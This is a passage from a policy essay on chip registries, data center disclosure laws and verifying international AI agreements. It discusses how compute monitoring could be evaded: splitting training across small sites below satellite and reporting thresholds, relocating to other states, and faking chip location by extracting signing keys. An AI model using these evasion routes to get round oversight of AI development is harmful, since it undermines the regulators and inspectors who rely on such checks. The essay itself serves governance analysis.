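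Publishing chip counts might encourage companies to install more chips, whereas publishing pollution figures can encourage them to pollute less. Investors tend to be impressed by more chips, and companies such as xAI have advertised their numbers. Neighbors know that less air pollution is better, but they would not know whether 50,000 accelerators was a good number or a bad one.

### Somebody has to be able to use it

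Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, argue that disclosure rules often fail because they ask for information that doesn't serve their stated purpose, because nobody checks the answers, or because accurate answers don't lead anyone to change what they do. They write about AI training data, but the argument applies equally well to buildings.

The paper's main example is the nutrition label. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped this sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Shoppers had plenty of information but no easy way to tell which of it was true.

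Local governments can avoid some of this by deciding who needs each figure before they write the rule. A water utility can use peak demand to size its pipes and, under an ordinance like Tucson's, suspend service to a customer that uses too much water. A council can compare last year's electricity use with the original forecast before it votes on an expansion. The timing of disclosure also matters. In The Dalles, residents saw Google's water figures only after the council had voted.

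It is hard to name a local user for public data on AI chips. Officials can check heat and electrical load from a figure in megawatts, and a tax appraiser can use a chip's model and purchase price without publishing them. If anyone could act on a public count of AI chips, it would probably be a national regulator or an outside researcher rather than the county that collected it.

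## Would knowing where the chips are help anyone oversee AI?

The national regulators and researchers who might act on a chip count care mostly about AI systems, not about heat or water. Some expect governments to agree eventually on limits for the most powerful models, and each government would then want to check that the others were complying. Inspectors can count accelerators because they are physical objects, while software is easy to copy and hide. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of accelerators or more.

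Accelerators also come from very few companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, only three firms make high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. A government that monitored these companies would have a good idea of how many accelerators exist, and could concentrate on where they go.

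### A registry of chips

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory compared eight proposals for regulating AI through international agreements. Seven include a chip location registry, a record of where AI chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how to start one without new technology. Each government would declare its existing chips, and international inspectors would visit the data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Monitors at the factories would track new chips.

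A chip could also prove its location remotely by answering signals from servers around the world. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,000 kilometers away. Using several servers narrows the location further, though usually to a region and not a building. The chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracts that key can fake the location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) includes a simpler check, in which the owner has to return a chip at short notice, which would be difficult if the owner had smuggled it abroad.

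Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centers. Permit files describe buildings, so they could only supplement a chip registry, but they would add locations that are often missing. In the data that Koopmanschap and Barten use, 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips have a known owner, but only 15 percent are in data centers that Epoch AI had identified. (Epoch AI now puts its coverage at 46 percent of computing capacity, a different measure.) Sales records can show who bought the chips, and a permit can supply the address and a limit on how many could run there. If a company declared 20,000 of the newer chips for a building with 104 megawatts of IT power, enough for 50,000, inspectors would know to ask about the spare capacity.

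President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report the location and computing power of very large clusters, initially those above 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,000 H100 equivalents. Scher and Thiergart wanted a lower threshold and inspections to check the reports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### How small a site can satellites find?

*How to Catch a GPU* divides enforcement into three problems. Governments have to stop monitored sites from breaking the agreement, make sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and find existing chips that are undeclared. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for undeclared chips would fail first as violations require less computing.

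Smaller sites are harder to spot mainly because their cooling equipment is less distinctive. A site with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of 2,000 square meters. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning. Small sites are also hard to identify from electricity records, since many ordinary businesses have loads of around 100 kilowatts.

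Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit for reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, based on a single test of an image classifier. The classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Four is a very small number, and they acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. The test also didn't account for anyone trying to hide a data center. If someone were, they write, sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e couldn't be ruled out.

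The ranking of the three problems partly depends on which of them have a drastic fallback. If monitoring fails, a government can cut the power to a known site, and if chip tracking fails, it can stop chip production. The search for hidden sites has no such fallback. Nuclear inspectors, whom *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses as a possible model, can at least take environmental samples, because uranium leaves traces, whereas AI accelerators leave none.

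The next table compares this floor with the thresholds in reporting laws. The ranges run from the older to the newer chips in the earlier comparison, at a PUE of 1.2.

| Threshold | Electrical size | Approximate computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| EU reporting scheme | 500 kW of IT power | 400–600 H100e |
| California AB 1577 | 10 MW | 7,000–10,000 H100e |
| Satellite detection, without concealment | About 10 MW | About 10,000 H100e |
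| Texas SB 6 | 75 MW | 51,000–76,000 H100e |
| Virginia site assessment law | 100 MW | 68,000–101,000 H100e |

The American laws therefore mostly cover sites that a satellite could find anyway. They can add the operator's name and a more accurate capacity figure, but they do little to reveal unknown sites. Only the EU scheme covers sites well below the size a satellite could find.

A lower threshold would mean many more filings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. Someone hiding a site wouldn't file, but filings from honest operators of small sites would still help investigators rule out those buildings and look harder at the rest.

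### What a chip count can't tell

A chip count puts a limit on what a site can do. California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If the chips run at 40 percent of their peak speed, a site with 10,000 H100e would need this long to get there:

10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 12.6 million seconds ≈ 146 days

A site with 100 H100e would need 40 years to complete the training run, so a regulator could safely ignore it if it worked alone. New Carlisle, with 818,000 H100e, would need less than two days. But its chip count would be the same if it spent the whole year answering users' questions. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could reliably distinguish training from answering questions if the operator was trying to deceive inspectors.

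The count is even less help with safety. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that developers must test whether a model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and deal with any unacceptable risk before releasing the model widely. To check compliance, an inspector has to know which model, data and code the developer used. Finding hidden data centers is only one part of the paper's scheme, which also involves checking that known sites have no undeclared uses and that declared uses are accurately described and follow the rules.

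*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that fingerprints and timestamps all data entering or leaving a cluster. If inspectors later ask, the operator must show that its declared work matches the recorded traffic. The method works only at sites the inspectors already know about, so a registry would be a useful first step. Baker and colleagues warn that methods relying on chips or attached devices will probably be evadable until research advances. Whistleblower programs and staff interviews are closer to ready, and neither requires a chip count.

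### Cloud customers, split training and relocation

The person using a chip may be on another continent. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates checks on where a chip is from checks on who uses it and for what. It suggests auditing how much computing cloud companies provide to each customer, but classes these audits as novel and relatively invasive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses comparing cloud companies to banks, since both stand between the customer and the regulated activity. The comparison fails for a developer that runs its own chips, because there is no intermediary.

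A developer could also split a training run across smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart imagine replacing one site of 100,000 H100s with 20 sites of 5,000. By the earlier arithmetic, each small site would need about 6 megawatts of IT power and 7 megawatts in total, which is below both AB 1577's threshold and the floor for satellite detection. Even if splitting the work raised the cost by 30 percent, a government determined to cheat could afford it. Google has already trained Gemini models across several data centers, though it connected them with its own fast network.

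Companies with nothing to hide have little reason to accept that extra cost, so large sites should remain a reasonable guide to lawful AI training. The problem would become serious once an agreement banned some kinds of training.

Better algorithms also weaken any fixed threshold. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. The developers with the most hardware would probably still build the most capable models, so a registry of large sites would stay useful for tracking them. It would be much less useful for controlling an ability that no longer required much hardware.

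Developers can avoid a state reporting law more easily by moving their computing to another state than by splitting it up. A developer in San Francisco can rent chips in a state with no such law, and its work will look the same. A national registry would cover every state, but other countries only if they joined. Federal land could also create gaps. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities, because foreign inspectors would have trouble getting in.

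### The case against a public map

A public map of chips could help thieves, saboteurs and spies. Theft is the biggest concern at small sites. A thousand accelerators at an assumed $30,000 each are worth $30 million, and they could sit in an ordinary office building without the neighbors knowing. Regulators would also learn the most from registering these small sites, which is a good reason to keep those entries confidential.

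The addresses of large campuses are already public, as Epoch AI's database shows. Publishing which company's unreleased models are in which building is more dangerous, because a foreign intelligence service would know where to recruit an employee. Keeping all copies of a dangerous model in a few secure data centers is one way to control it, but this would make the addresses of those data centers even more sensitive.

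Another objection is that a rival government can learn from American permit files what AI hardware the United States has, without giving anything in return. This matters little for large sites, which satellites can see, but exact counts by chip model might be worth keeping secret to offer in a negotiation.

Confidential filing addresses most of these worries, but outside researchers couldn't correct mistakes in the registry, and a single database of every site would be an attractive target for hackers. Baker and colleagues add that verification can concentrate information and power in the hands of whoever runs it. They recommend covering only large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve the use of any tool that can also shut chips down.

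### Laws aimed at developers and at chips

Several newer laws and bills regulate AI developers or the chips themselves rather than the buildings that house the chips. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review, with some provisions starting in 2027. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to summarize their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and these summaries are exempt from the public records law. None of these documents has to state where the developer's chips are or how many it uses.

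SB 53 also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger, if their job involves assessing or managing such risks. The state could learn far more from one of these employees about how safely a company trains its models than from any hardware filing.

California's SB 53 limits cities' power to ask AI developers about their chips. It overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how AI developers manage catastrophic risk. A city should still be able to ask every data center for its electrical capacity, but if it asked AI developers for chip counts because it feared dangerous models, it would probably lose in court.

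Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and that the state opened registration in November. The act too covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which must report safety incidents within 72 hours. On the registration form described in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a company gives its names, major owners, contacts and office addresses. It could complete the form truthfully without mentioning a data center. Illinois has a similar law that starts in 2027.

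The main proposal in Congress, the Chip Security Act, is meant to stop smuggling to China. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the bill as introduced would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips before companies export, re-export or transfer them. A chip that stayed at an American site might never need location verification. The Commerce Department would also study further measures, including ways to verify what a chip is computing.

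Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) says the location check could use inspections, company statements or signals from the chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that a built-in location feature would give attackers a new way in. That objection applies much less to inspections than to signals from the chip.

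The Chip Security Act is close to passing as part of the annual defense bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the defense bill's negotiated text on December 8. A day later, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version included the act and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. In May, the Senate unanimously passed a separate bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

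| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it reveals about hardware | Who sees that |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Nothing directly | Nobody |
| New York RAISE Act | Registration open, in effect from January 1, 2027 | Nothing; office addresses only | Nobody |
| Chip Security Act | In the final defense bill, not yet passed | Location of exported chips, perhaps only roughly | Chipmakers and the Commerce Department |
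| Senate whistleblower bill | Passed the Senate | Tips about illegal exports | The Commerce Department |
| California AB 1577 | Signed in September | Installed IT capacity of each site | The state; the public gets totals |

Hardware records could help California enforce SB 53. Each year, starting by January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise on whether to update the law's definitions, and must consider whether outsiders can verify which companies they cover. The state now relies largely on what developers say about their own training to determine who has crossed the 10²⁶ threshold. A company that rented 100,000 H100e for six months could reach the threshold in about 15 days, so the state would have good reason to question the company if it denied having done so. But the state would need to know who rented the chips, and AB 1577 doesn't require operators to name their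 tenants.
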